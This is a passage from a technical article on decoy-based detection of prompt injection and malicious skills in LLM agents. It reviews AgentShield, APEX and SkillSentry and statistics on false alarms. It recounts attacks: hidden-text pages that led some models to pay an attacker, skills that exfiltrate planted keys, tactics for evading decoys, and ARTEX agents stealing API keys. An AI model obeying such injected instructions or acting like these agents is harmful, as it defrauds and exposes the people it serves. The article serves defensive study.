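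The detector also has to recognise the fake credential when it leaks. A search for the exact string fails if the agent encodes the credential or reveals it one character at a time. In a test on a model with about 7 billion parameters, simple string matching scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector that reads the model's internal activations scored 0.998. The researchers knew where the credentials were and call the figure a laboratory result. The detector also needs access to those activations, which customers of commercial models don't have. The prototype does not cover credentials inside tool calls, although an agent with an email tool could easily leak one that way.

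### AgentShield

AgentShield has the most detailed published test of these ideas. Rassul and Rashid built it from decoy tools, fake credentials and an allowlist. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates settings such as a bank and a messaging service and hides injections in tool results. They wrote 176 attack prompts in English, Kurdish, Arabic, and text that switches between languages. Their agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, with 512 attack runs for each model.

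AgentShield caught 117 of the 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini (90.7%) and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. Across all attempts, including those that failed, it caught 25.8% to 36.5%. It raised no alerts in 485 harmless runs on GPT-4o-mini, but Rassul and Rashid have not yet measured false alarms on the other three models.

The language results support the argument for watching what an agent does instead of what it reads. A filter from ProtectAI flagged 97.5% of harmless Kurdish inputs and 75.0% of harmless Arabic ones. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms but caught only about 1% of the attacks in each language, including English, compared with 37.3% of indirect injections in Fomin's test. AgentShield raised no false alarms in any of the languages tested.

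However, decoys produced a minority of its alerts. On GPT-4o-mini the allowlist fired 120 times and the decoy tools 15. The fake credentials never fired in the standard tests, because agents in AgentDojo don't browse files. The 90.7% detection rate therefore mainly reflects the allowlist. An allowlist is easy to complete in a benchmark, where the legitimate recipients are known in advance, but harder in a company whose mailbox receives messages from new people every day. Rassul and Rashid acknowledge that this layer depends on a complete allowlist for each environment. The test with no false alarms doesn't show what happens when the list is incomplete.

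It is also unclear how many attacks succeeded. The paper counts 125 successful attacks on GPT-5-mini in one place and gives that model an attack success rate of 0% in another. For GPT-4o-mini, 129 successes in 512 runs would be about 25%, but the paper's summary puts the success rate at 10% or less. The figures may rest on different definitions of success. One count might include every run in which the agent made a forbidden call, and the other only runs in which the attacker reached the final goal. On the first definition, catching 125 of 125 would be nearly automatic, because the traps look for forbidden calls. Without a single definition, the detection rates for successful attacks are hard to interpret.

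Rassul and Rashid also tested attackers who knew about the traps, in 1,728 runs across three levels of knowledge. Seven attacks evaded AgentShield on the open models and none on the commercial ones. The absence of evasions on the commercial models is odd, because 12 of the 129 successful attacks in the standard test escaped detection on GPT-4o-mini. One explanation is that few of the adaptive attacks worked at all. The researchers wrote the standard prompts by hand and leave automatically optimised attacks for later work, so the test provides little evidence about a persistent attacker who refines an injection over many attempts.

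AgentShield's alerts can also serve as training data. Rassul and Rashid trained a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, on 30 features of the agent's behaviour, such as how many tools it called and whether it gathered data before writing anything. The trap alerts supplied the examples of hijacked runs, so nobody had to label them by hand. On runs held back from training, the classifier found 99.1% of the hijacked ones and raised no false alarms on 525 harmless samples. It did nearly as well on models and languages that were not in its training data.

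A classifier like this would be most valuable if it recognised attacks that don't set off a trap. The test didn't measure that, because every hijacked run in it had set off a trap. The test does show that behaviour around a trap alert is similar across models and languages. The 12 attacks that AgentShield missed on GPT-4o-mini would be a better test.

Another team found AgentShield less effective on a second benchmark. *APEX* (2026) presents a competing defence and compares it with AgentShield, among others, using agents that ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On AgentDojo, AgentShield cut the attack success rate from 17.01% to 0.48%, but on part of Agent Security Bench it cut the rate only from 59.80% to 42.50%. Agent Security Bench gives the agent extra tools that serve the attack, and an injection can direct the agent straight to them. The attacker then doesn't need to explore, so the agent is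 less likely to come across a decoy.

AgentDojo may also be too easy a benchmark to separate good defences from weak ones. The same comparison tested spotlighting, a simple method that marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Spotlighting cut the attack success rate to 0.16% on AgentDojo but left it at 51.13% on the other benchmark. It raises no alerts, so defenders can't use it to detect attacks.

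The agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks with AgentShield in place. Completion fell from 88.66% to 83.51% on AgentDojo and from 88.24% to 82.35% on the other benchmark. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks, so the difference there is about five tasks and could be due to chance. Or the traps may sometimes disrupt harmless work, so defenders should measure completed tasks as well as false alarms.

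### How many harmless runs are enough

A test with no false alarms does not show that the false alarm rate is zero. The Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating a proportion, contains every rate that is compatible with the observed result. If a detector raises no alerts in *n* harmless runs, a true rate *f* is compatible with that result as long as *f* is no more than *z* standard errors above zero:

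*f* ≤ *z* × √(*f* × (1 − *f*) / *n*).

Squaring both sides and solving for *f* gives

*f* ≤ *z*² / (*n* + *z*²).

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96, so the upper limit is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84). With 485 runs it is 0.79%, the figure Rassul and Rashid report. *Optional Traps* gives 16.1% for an event that never happened in 20 sessions, which also matches the formula.

Attacks are so rare that most alerts would be false if the false-alarm rate were at its upper limit of 0.79%. The table applies the earlier formula for the share of correct alerts, with a successful attack in 1 of every 10,000 runs and a detector that catches 90.7% of these attacks.

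| Harmless runs, none with an alert | Upper limit on the false alarm rate | Share of correct alerts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.1% | about 0.06% |
| 97 | 3.8% | about 0.24% |
| 485 | 0.79% | about 1.1% |
| 38,400 | 0.01% | about 48% |
| 381,000 | 0.001% | about 90% |

AgentShield's test therefore guarantees only that at least about 1 alert in 90 would be real. The share could be far higher, since the false alarm rate may be well below its upper limit, but 485 runs are too few to establish that. To lower the limit to 0.01%, a defender would need about 38,400 harmless runs without an alert, and even then up to half of the alerts could be false.

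The formula also assumes that the 485 runs are independent, but 485 is exactly five times AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, so Rassul and Rashid may have run each task five times. If so, the test covered only 97 different situations. A task that never needs an unapproved recipient will raise no alert however often the agent repeats it. In the worst case, repeats add no information and the limit is 3.8%, as shown in the second row of the table.

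Tests on the necessary scale exist for other kinds of monitor. The project page of CloneGuard, a tool that watches coding agents, reports a false alarm rate of 0.0024% for one of its rules, or about five alerts in 208,127 recorded sessions. This is the project's own measurement, on software tasks from public benchmarks. Old recordings were enough for the test because the rule only needs a record of what an agent did.

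A test of decoys can't take this shortcut, because a recording made without a decoy tool doesn't show whether the agent would have called it. The defender needs new runs with the decoy in place. At the median of eight minutes per run measured by Zheng and colleagues, 38,400 runs would take more than 200 days one after another. A company whose agents already do 2,000 tasks a day could collect that many in under three weeks by adding silent decoys to those agents. It would investigate each alert before letting the decoys interrupt anything.

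### Choosing a name for a decoy tool

A decoy tool's name and description largely determine how often a harmless run touches it. The defaults in prompt-shield include admin_shell, sudo_execute_raw and priv_esc_helper. An agent that sorts mail or books travel has little reason to call tools with such names, so accidental calls should be rare. But an attacker who knows that the agent has decoys can guess what these tools are for. *Beyond Pattern Matching* assumes in its threat model that attackers have read prompt-shield's source code, which contains all five default names. Operators can replace these names with their own, and would need to do so against such an attacker.

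The decoys in the Beelzebub configuration have more ordinary names, user-account-manager and system-log, and are meant to sit alongside legitimate tools such as get_user_info and search_audit_logs. If a user asks when a colleague last logged in, the model could reasonably choose either system-log or search_audit_logs. The decoys' descriptions state that they require administrator privileges, which might deter the model from using them for an ordinary question. The project recommends making decoys look useful and also expects a well-functioning agent to ignore them entirely, but it doesn't report how often agents do so.

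There is already one example of a legitimate agent using a decoy key. In a multi-agent test in *Optional Traps*, the agent had the correct key in its prompt, but it read the page with the fake key, used that key instead of its own and lost its access. In another run, a legitimate agent with a different model saw the fake key and didn't use it. Two runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the old assumption about honeypots, that legitimate users have no reason to touch them, is less safe when the users are language models. *Optional Traps* recommends limited, reversible responses, such as the 15-minute block it used.

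Decoy tools are probably better at catching untargeted attacks than targeted ones. An attacker who knows the agent's tools can name the one to use, so the agent has no need to consider a decoy. An attacker who sends the same injection to many unknown agents has to describe the goal in general terms and let the model choose the tool. The model may then try a decoy first if its description fits that goal.

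A defender can reduce the conflict by choosing a decoy that is plausible for the company but outside the agent's job. For example, a tool for changing the bank details on employees' pay records has an ordinary name, and an attacker would like to use it, but an agent that sorts customer complaints never needs it. It would be a poor decoy for an agent in the personnel department. The defender can then run the agent on its usual tasks with several candidate decoys and remove any that it calls. Using different decoy names in each deployment also prevents attackers from learning them all from one public list.

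### Attacks that use only approved tools and recipients

Even well-chosen traps miss an attack that stays within the agent's normal work. Rassul and Rashid say that AgentShield can't catch an attacker who uses approved tools, valid values and approved recipients. For example, an injection could make the agent email a false payment instruction to the company's own accountant. The agent uses its usual email tool, the accountant is on the allowlist, and the message contains no fake credential. AgentShield would also miss an attacker who has taken over an approved supplier's mailbox and has the agent send confidential files there.

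*APEX* covers part of this gap by putting the decoys in the data. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the system turns the user's request into a contract, which lists the permitted actions and where the values in each action may come from. It then plants unique markers in the data the agent reads, in places the task should take nothing from. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and send the summary to a colleague, and the page contains an instruction to copy in another address. The system could replace that address with a marker before the model sees the page. If the model then tries to send the email to the marker, it must have taken a recipient from the page, which the user never permitted. The system stops the call before it runs.

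A separate check rejects any action or value that the contract doesn't justify. The full system reduced the attack success rate to 0% on five of six benchmarks and 0.56% on the sixth. On the part of Agent Security Bench that AgentShield handled poorly, removing the markers left the rate at 0%, but removing the contract check raised it to 57.60%. The markers mattered more on MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned MCP tools, where removing them raised the rate from 0% to 6.45% and removing the check raised it to 4.15%. The markers may have helped there because poisoned tools can put an attacker's value into an otherwise legitimate action.

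The system still does not cover attacks in which the user's request permits both the action and the source of the values. The invoice agent's user, for example, asked it to pay the invoices in the mailbox, so the account numbers are supposed to come from emails, and the attacker's number does too. Replacing the numbers with markers would also prevent the agent from paying genuine invoices. To recognise the fraudulent number, the harness needs information from outside the mailbox, such as the account the company last used for that supplier, or confirmation from a person who telephones the supplier before approving the change.

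## Running untrusted skills and web pages in a decoy environment

A decoy in a working agent raises an alert only after an attack has reached that agent. A defender can also look for attacks in advance by giving a suspect skill or web page to an expendable agent in a decoy environment and recording what the agent does. This agent has no real accounts, so the defender can let an attack run to completion. The defender can also choose a task that makes unneeded actions easy to spot.

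### Browsers that searched for malicious websites

The approach goes back to client honeypots, which Gelenbe and colleagues define as systems that search for malware and compromised websites instead of waiting for attackers. *Automated Web Patrol with Strider HoneyMonkeys*, by Wang, Beck and colleagues, describes a Microsoft system that did this with browsers in 2005. A program opened a web page in Internet Explorer inside a virtual machine, waited about two minutes and clicked on nothing. Without a click to approve an installation, the browser should not create program files outside its own folders. If one appeared there, the page had exploited a weakness in the browser, whether or not anyone had seen the attack before.

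In the system's first stage, machines without security updates visited up to ten pages at once and re-tested them one at a time if anything changed. In the second, other unpatched machines followed the redirects from each malicious page to find the sites behind it. In the third, fully or almost fully patched machines kept revisiting the malicious pages to see whether any could infect an up-to-date computer.

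HoneyMonkey scanned 16,190 suspicious addresses and found that 207 (1.28%) attacked the browser. Following the redirections raised the total to 752. Among a million popular pages, the first stage found 710 malicious ones (0.071%). Initially, none of the 752 could infect a fully patched machine. In early July 2005, one of them began to do so through a publicly known weakness that had no patch yet. HoneyMonkey found the page within two and a half hours of scanning, and this was the first real attack on that weakness reported to Microsoft. Over the next five days, 26 of the 752 pages began using the same attack.

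HoneyMonkey could use such a simple rule because its browser only had to display a page. Many agent skills are supposed to read files, run programs and contact outside services, so a new file or connection is weak evidence of an attack.

### Skills that misbehave only under certain conditions

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 98,380 skills from two public registries for malicious ones. They flagged 4,287 by pattern matching, helped by a language model, and ran each in a container with fake keys. Of the 762 that did something suspicious, two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools that handle sensitive things, such as password managers and security testing programs. In the malicious skills, 84.2% of the harmful elements were in the written instructions, so a scanner that reads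 only the scripts would miss most of them.

Each container ran for at most 60 seconds. To find out what this missed, the researchers examined 413 of the candidates that had passed the test. Of these, 93.2% contained triggers that had not activated in that time, and 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions. If the sample is representative, the test missed about 80 multi-session attacks. If every skill with a dormant trigger were also malicious, the true share of malicious skills would be about 4%, not 0.16%.

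A longer run doesn't help if the trigger is a file or an account that the sandbox lacks. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a test of 3,156 suspect skills, with mock credentials placed where skills normally look for them: in environment variables, configuration files and the values passed to the skill. Of these skills, 1,427 showed at least one sign of a leak, and the researchers then reviewed them by hand. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) describes a system that prepares files, mock credentials and saved state for each test. It also supplies imitation applications, such as a mock Gmail command, when the sandbox can't run the real ones.

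A well-stocked environment makes hidden behaviour more likely to appear. It doesn't show whether the task required the behaviour or whether the skill caused it, because the agent might have done the same thing without the skill.

### How SkillSentry tests a skill

*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a controlled experiment. As an invented example, suppose a company wants to install a skill that formats documents. One of the skill's scripts looks for a file of cloud keys in the user's home folder and, if the file exists, sends its contents to an outside server.

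SkillSentry first writes a contract that lists the files, services, operations and output the advertised task needs. It bases the contract on the skill's description, the user's input and the company's rules. A skill can't widen the contract by requesting more permissions. In the example, the contract covers reading the chosen document and saving a formatted copy.

The system then reads the package for behaviour that might go beyond the contract and writes a test plan for each suspected case. The plan states what might trigger the behaviour, what the skill would then do, why this would break the contract, and what evidence would show it had happened. Each point has to cite a passage in the package, and a language model acting as a critic discards plans that the passages don't support. For the formatter, the plan would cite the lines that check for the key file and predict an upload if the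 file exists.

Next, SkillSentry builds two simulated environments. The ordinary world contains only what the task needs. The honey world is the same except for one decoy, the smallest addition that could trigger the suspected behaviour. In this example, the decoy is a fake key file with a unique marker. If a run shows that the script also checks for a certain setting, the next honey world can include that setting, but only if both the package and the record of the run support the change.

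The agent does the same task four times, from the same starting state in each world.

| | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world | Reads the document and saves a formatted copy | Reads the document, saves a formatted copy, and looks for the key file without finding it |
| Honey world | Reads the document and saves a formatted copy | Reads the document, saves a formatted copy, opens the fake key file and sends its contents to the server |

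In each world, SkillSentry removes every completed effect that also occurred without the skill. Nothing important remains in the ordinary world, because the search for the key file failed. In the honey world, two effects remain: the skill opened the key file and uploaded its contents. Comparing the two worlds shows that the decoy triggered both effects.

A verifier then checks that each remaining effect was completed and that something in the package explains it. It relies on tool call results and changes in the environment, not the agent's own account. In ambiguous cases, a further review checks whether the task could legitimately require the action, and it can withdraw findings but not add them. The formatter's task doesn't require the key file or the upload, so SkillSentry reports the skill as unsafe. If the test had never reached the suspicious lines, the verdict would have been "unresolved".

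The runs without the skill also prevent false alarms from agents that read credential files while gathering context. If the agent opens the key file in both honey-world runs, SkillSentry subtracts the event. One pair of runs may not be enough, because an agent's behavior varies between runs. If the agent opens the file in 20% of runs for unrelated reasons, the chance that it does so with the skill but not without it is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. The chance of the same accident in two independent pairs is 0.16², or about 2.6%. In the cases that Li, Ying and colleagues describe in detail, SkillSentry repeated suspicious operations before reporting them. The requirement that the package explain the effect also helps rule out accidents.

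### Completed, attempted and skipped actions

SkillSentry counts only completed effects, so the decoy environment has to let harmful actions succeed. If egress control blocked the formatter's upload, SkillSentry would not count it. The environment therefore needs an imitation server that accepts the upload.

The decoys can be ordinary files as well as credentials. One real skill that Li, Ying and colleagues tested was advertised as deleting temporary files only after the user confirmed. SkillSentry put fake files in the folder and gave no confirmation, and the skill deleted them anyway. When the agent did the same task without the skill, it left the files untouched. Another skill, advertised as a read-only dashboard, made a shared log folder writable by every user of the machine. This broke the skill's contract, but the cause could be careless programming rather than malice. SkillSentry detects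 skills that do more than they advertise, but a person still has to judge the author's intent.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent skips dangerous actions and records what it skipped and why. A skipped action can count as evidence if the instruction for it is in the skill. The agent's refusal alone doesn't count, because the agent may have described a danger that the skill never contained. This approach requires a less elaborate environment than SkillSentry's, but skipping a step may hide whatever would have followed it.

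Truong-Le and colleagues tested their system on 80 malicious skills and 60 harmless ones. The complete system caught 68 of the malicious skills and flagged 5 of the harmless ones. They also measured F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 was 0.70 using only a language model's reading of the skill, 0.85 with sandbox evidence added, and 0.89 with matches from scanning rules added as well.

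Both systems use language models to interpret the evidence. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a method that uses fixed rules to make the final decision. For example, one rule confirms an attack if a fake credential appears in an outgoing request. Each run has its own fake credential, so a leaked credential identifies the skill and the run that leaked it.

### SkillSentry's results

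Li, Ying and colleagues compared SkillSentry with three scanners in seven configurations: two of SkillSpector, three of Cisco's Skill Scanner and two of Skill Vetter. SkillSpector and Skill Scanner analyse the code and can add a language model's review. Skill Vetter uses a model to inspect the package, and its two configurations ran under different agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw. The detection rates below are shares of all the harmful skills in each benchmark.

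On HarmfulSkillBench, which contains only harmful skills, SkillSentry caught 99.50% of them. Skill Vetter with OpenClaw caught 89.00%, and the five configurations of the other two scanners each caught 10% or less. SkillTrustBench and MalSkillBench also contain clean skills. On SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry's F1 was 96.08%, and the best of the other scanners reached 90.14%. On MalSkillBench, SkillSentry's F1 was 96.43%, slightly below the 97.44% of Skill Vetter with OpenClaw.

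The researchers also tested four ways of rewriting or rearranging harmful skills without changing their effects. SkillSentry's F1 averaged 92.95% across the four methods, while the best rival on each method averaged 80.07%. But SkillSentry flagged 18% of the clean skills with one method and missed 24% of the harmful ones with another. In a separate test on clean skills to which attackers had added a harmful function, SkillSpector with a language model had a higher F1 than SkillSentry, 89.63% against 86.32%, but it flagged 29.47% of the clean skills, compared with 3.94% for SkillSentry.

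The researchers removed parts of SkillSentry one at a time to see which mattered. Without decoys, average F1 on the two mixed benchmarks fell from 96.26% to 85.48%. Without the comparison runs, the average false alarm rate rose from 3.24% to 10%. Running tasks without first reading the package caused the largest loss, cutting the detection rate to 8% on SkillTrustBench and 4% on MalSkillBench. Decoys alone detected little because the unguided tasks rarely triggered the harmful code.

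This limits SkillSentry's use against novel attacks. It can confirm a behaviour that nobody has seen before, but only if something in the package first looks suspicious. If the model that reads the package misses the relevant passage, SkillSentry won't build the decoy that would have exposed the attack.

The figures for the reduced versions seem to come from tests on few skills. Li, Ying and colleagues say that only their cost measurement used a sample, but many of the percentages fit samples of 25 harmful and 25 clean skills. For example, the version that read the package without running it detected 80% of harmful skills on SkillTrustBench, with a false alarm rate of 12%, and 86.96% of its alerts were correct. Those are exactly the figures that 20 catches and 3 false alarms would give. Without the verifier, the false alarm rate on MalSkillBench was 50%, and the other results for that version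 fit one false alarm among only two clean skills. The loss from unguided testing is too large to be due to sampling chance, but the smaller differences between versions may be.

SkillSentry's F1 on SkillTrustBench ranged from 81.82% to 96.08% depending on the language model it used. The average score was 93.57% when the same model designed the tests and judged the results, but 73.89% when different models did the two tasks. The researchers suggest that two models may interpret the contract differently.

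SkillSentry took about two minutes and 188,000 input tokens per skill on a sample of 200 skills from SkillTrustBench. Skill Vetter with OpenClaw took 22 seconds and about 3,100 tokens. At SkillSentry's rate, testing the 48,682 skills in the ClawHub registry in March 2026 one at a time would take 67 days and more than nine billion input tokens. A company could more easily test the few skills that its employees want to install.

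### How many flagged skills would be malicious

Benchmarks contain a far higher share of harmful skills than a registry does. The table applies the earlier formula for the share of correct alerts to the published rates for SkillSentry and Skill Vetter under OpenClaw. One column assumes that 1% of skills are malicious, and the other uses the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues confirmed.

| System and benchmark | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Correct alerts at 1% | Correct alerts at 0.16% |
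|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSentry, SkillTrustBench | 96.12% | 4.15% | about 19% | about 3.6% |
| Skill Vetter, SkillTrustBench | 97.52% | 49.48% | about 2% | about 0.3% |
| SkillSentry, MalSkillBench | 94.74% | 2.33% | about 29% | about 6% |
| Skill Vetter, MalSkillBench | 98.73% | 3.88% | about 20% | about 4% |

Skill Vetter's lead over SkillSentry on MalSkillBench disappears when malicious skills are rare, because false alarms then matter more than the few extra attacks it catches. On SkillTrustBench, the two systems detect similar shares of harmful skills, but if 1% of skills were harmful, about 19% of SkillSentry's alerts would be correct, compared with 2% of Skill Vetter's.

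If 10 of every 1,000 skills were malicious and SkillSentry performed as it did on SkillTrustBench, it would raise about 51 alerts per 1,000 skills, 41 of them false. That would be too many for an alarm that interrupts working agents. It is more acceptable before installation, when a false alarm only delays a skill and the reviewer receives a record of the action that broke the contract.

### When an attack works but the skill is not at fault

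A skill can also be dangerous because an honest author made a mistake. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, looked for such mistakes in all the skills on ClawHub. In their scenario, the agent passes injected text to a skill whose code then executes it.

The researchers reproduced 40 flagged cases in a sandbox with canary credentials (honeytokens) and blocked outbound traffic. They sent each skill a harmless payload containing a marker and counted the attack as successful if the marker reached a monitored output. The attack succeeded in 24 cases, including 21 of the 22 involving flaws in the skill's own code and 3 of the 4 where the skill printed a credential. It failed in all 14 cases where the only flagged problem was an outdated software library. The researchers chose many of the cases to cover different types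 of flaw, so these success rates aren't estimates for the whole registry.

They then gave 200 other flagged skills to a live agent running on GPT-4o-mini, together with content containing an injection. The payload ran with 97 of the skills. But in 95 of these cases, the agent had put the attacker's text into a shell command, and the shell executed it before the skill started.

To separate the two causes, the researchers repeated the 97 attacks with the original shell tool and with a tool that starts programs without a shell. The payload ran with 92 skills under the shell tool and with 10 under the other. A sandbox that looked only for the marker would have counted all 97 skills as flawed, but a manual review found flaws in only 41. SkillSentry makes a different comparison, keeping the tools the same and removing the skill. To find which passage of a document caused an alert, a defender needs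 a further comparison in which parts of the text are removed or masked.

Replacing the shell tool stopped most of the attacks without any change to the skills, which suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on finding every flawed skill.

### Agents sent to live malicious pages

Researchers can test web pages the same way, although few seem to have published results from live malicious sites. Zscaler tested agents built on 26 language models against the two campaigns its researchers found in 2026.

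In one campaign, a website offered documentation for a fake Python library. The attackers used hidden text and the page's metadata to tell agents that they had to buy a $3 developer licence to fix an error, and included code for a small payment in the cryptocurrency Ether. Zscaler gave its agent a browser and a payment tool in a sandbox with no real money. The agent had no spending limit and a general instruction to help developers with coding problems. Agents built on 4 of the 26 models made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

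The four payments are evidence that the page could deceive an agent, but not that it had deceived one outside the laboratory. The attacker's wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for, and Zscaler suspects that the attacker had used the wallet in earlier frauds. The share of models that paid also doesn't measure how often the attack would succeed against agents in general, because companies don't use the 26 models equally often and may limit spending or ask the user to confirm payments.

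It is also unclear what persuaded the four models. The page showed human visitors the same demand for payment, so an agent could have decided to buy the licence without obeying any hidden instruction. The agent's task was broad enough that buying a licence might have been a reasonable way to fix an error. A narrower task, such as only summarising the page, would have given clearer evidence, because any payment would have been outside the task, much as any new program was outside the task of a HoneyMonkey browser.

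Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that he suspected the attacker chose payments of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. A decoy payment tool would record payments of any size.

The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told models to treat the fake site as the official one. Zscaler asked the models which addresses they would trust. No model accepted the fake site when the official one was available for comparison. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when shown it alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when shown it alone. An agent can make a false recommendation without touching a decoy, as with the false answer about the safe in CyberArk's example. To catch this, the defender has to know the right answer and check the agent's reply against it.

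A patrol of the open web would also be expensive. Suppose that malicious pages were as common as in HoneyMonkey's sample of popular pages, about 1 in 1,400, and that each worked on the agent in 20% of runs. At the 14 runs per page calculated earlier for that success rate, the defender would need about 20,000 runs to find each malicious page. HoneyMonkey found malicious pages 18 times as often when it started from suspicious addresses. An agent patrol could start from pages that contain hidden text or known injection phrases, but like Google's search, it would miss other malicious pages. Any patrol also depends on sites showing its agents the same content they show other visitors.

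### Choosing the model for the expendable agent

HoneyMonkey's results depended on the version of Windows XP used to visit the pages and how fully it was patched. Of the 752 malicious addresses, 688 could infect an unpatched copy with the first service pack, and 204 could infect an unpatched copy with the second. Only 17 could infect a partly patched copy, and none could infect a fully patched one. The unpatched copy with the first service pack was best for finding malicious pages, while visits with the fully patched copy showed whether any of them threatened users who kept their computers up to date.

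A defender has a similar choice to make about the language model. A susceptible model follows more injections and so reveals more attacks, while the model that the company's real agents use shows which attacks matter to the company now. In a pilot study by Li, Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o passed on values that looked like ordinary input but refused to pass on values that were recognisably code, even when the injected text told it to. An expendable agent with GPT-4o would therefore have missed the cruder attacks, which could still work on a company that uses a smaller model.

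A defender can use the two models in sequence. Suppose 10 of 10,000 documents contain an injection that hijacks a susceptible model in 60% of runs and the production model in 5%. The susceptible model needs 4 runs per document for at least a 95% chance of revealing each attack, or 40,000 runs in total. The production model would need 59 runs per document, or 590,000 in total. If the defender tests every document on the susceptible model first and then tests only the flagged ones on the production model, the second step adds about 590 runs, plus 59 for every false alarm.

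This saving depends on the susceptible model falling for whatever would hijack the production model. HoneyMonkey's machines could be ranked roughly from easy to hard to infect by their Windows updates, but language models have no such ranking. Four models paid in Zscaler's first test, and only two models, neither of them among those four, accepted the fake DeBank site in the second. A weak model may also fail to complete an attack that takes many steps. A defender can reduce the risk of missing attacks by using several susceptible models from different developers and testing a random share of the remaining documents on the production model.

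Even the model that looks safest today may be hijacked later. HoneyMonkey caught the July 2005 attack because its patched machines kept revisiting pages that had infected only machines with missing patches. A defender can likewise save the documents and pages that hijacked a susceptible model and retest them on the production model. Pages need regular visits because attackers may improve them. Saved documents don't change, but they need retesting whenever the company moves its agents to a new model.

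## Decoy agent services exposed to the internet

Companies often run the services their agents depend on. A model server runs the language model, a gateway passes requests to models from several suppliers, and MCP servers provide the tools. An attacker who can reach one of these services over the internet can send requests to it directly, steal the credentials stored on it, or tamper with the tools that agents load from it. These attacks don't depend on an agent reading an instruction hidden in a document.

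A defender can study such attacks by putting an imitation of the service online. Phone honeypots were hard for attackers to find, but online decoys are easier to find because scanning programs constantly try internet addresses to see which services answer. It is harder to decide how the imitation should respond and to pick out the few interesting visits among thousands of routine ones.

### Contact is common on the open internet

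Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs MadPot, a network of tens of thousands of decoys. In 2026, a new decoy received its first exploit aimed at AI software after a median of 107 minutes, down from 19.5 hours in 2024, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). The fastest came after 87 seconds. Attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third.

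More than 70% of the AI exploits that MadPot recorded that year had not appeared in AWS's data before. However, nearly half of these new exploits used flaws published in 2026, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026), so a defender who followed the announcements could have written a rule for them. AWS promoted its own security products alongside the findings.

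Large attack counts can come from very few attackers. The research firm GreyNoise set up fake installations of Ollama, a popular program for running language models, and recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Hackread's *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers*. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* quotes GreyNoise's finding that two IP addresses produced 80,469 sessions in eleven days, starting on 28 December. If both figures come from the same decoys, those two addresses produced 88% of the sessions.

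A single call to a decoy tool inside a working agent justifies an investigation, but a single visit to a decoy on the open internet doesn't, because scanners visit everything. Defenders there have to wait for a rarer event, such as the use of a stolen credential. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* describes an MCP decoy that required no login and ran from May to July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it, 596 of them used the protocol, and 24 exploited it. Intruders later used three of the credentials they had stolen there against a live AWS account. Alerting on every visit would have produced about 1,000 alerts, most of them useless, while alerting on the use of stolen credentials would have produced very few, all of them worth investigating.

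### Prepared answers or a real model

Visitors to a fake model server expect answers to their questions. The defender can write the answers in advance or connect a real model to generate them. A real model can keep a conversation going indefinitely, so an intruder may stay longer and reveal more. Some honeypots that imitate a command shell already use language models for this reason.

Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, argue against using a real model in a decoy that imitates an AI service. With a real model, every visit costs money, and the response time varies in ways visitors can measure. Researchers can't reproduce a session because the model answers differently each time. Visitors can also manipulate the model and use it for their own purposes, which exposes the decoy itself to the abuse it was meant to study.

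An attack in autumn 2026 shows what that abuse could look like. Criminals ran AI agents on ARTEX, an open-source program released that July for planning and carrying out attacks. Between 3 October and 5 November, these agents sent requests to MadPot decoys, CJ Moses wrote on the AWS security blog. The decoys posed as services that provide access to language models. In the main campaign, the agents stole keys for such services and used them to pay for their own model requests, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. A decoy that answered these agents with a real model would have supplied the next steps of the attack.

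The same case shows how much a decoy can record before it answers. A model keeps no memory between requests, so an agent's harness has to send the relevant history each time. The ARTEX requests contained the agents' operating memory, including records naming hundreds of targets, though the attackers hadn't necessarily broken into all of them. A useless answer would probably end the visit, but the defender would already have the history.

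Prepared answers are safe, but a visitor can detect them by asking a question with a checkable answer, or by asking often enough to see replies repeat. Hammouchi and Lenzini accept this weakness because only a small minority of visitors test for it. That minority probably includes the most capable attackers, whom a defender would most like to observe.

There is little evidence on how much a real model adds. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* compares two configurations. In the first, a model wrote fake pages and credentials for each web application before any attack. The second added a model that placed new decoys during the attack. ARTEX did not break into a real application in either configuration, and the other outcomes did not differ significantly. The advance planning cost about $2.00 to $2.40 per application, and the live model added almost $2 per attacked run.

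This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the live model, because the second configuration also had extra rules for identifying attackers. In both configurations, the system moved identified attackers to an isolated copy of the application, so real software provided much of the decoy's depth. A convincing web page is also easier to prepare than a convincing answer to any question a visitor might ask a language model.

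### How InferD works

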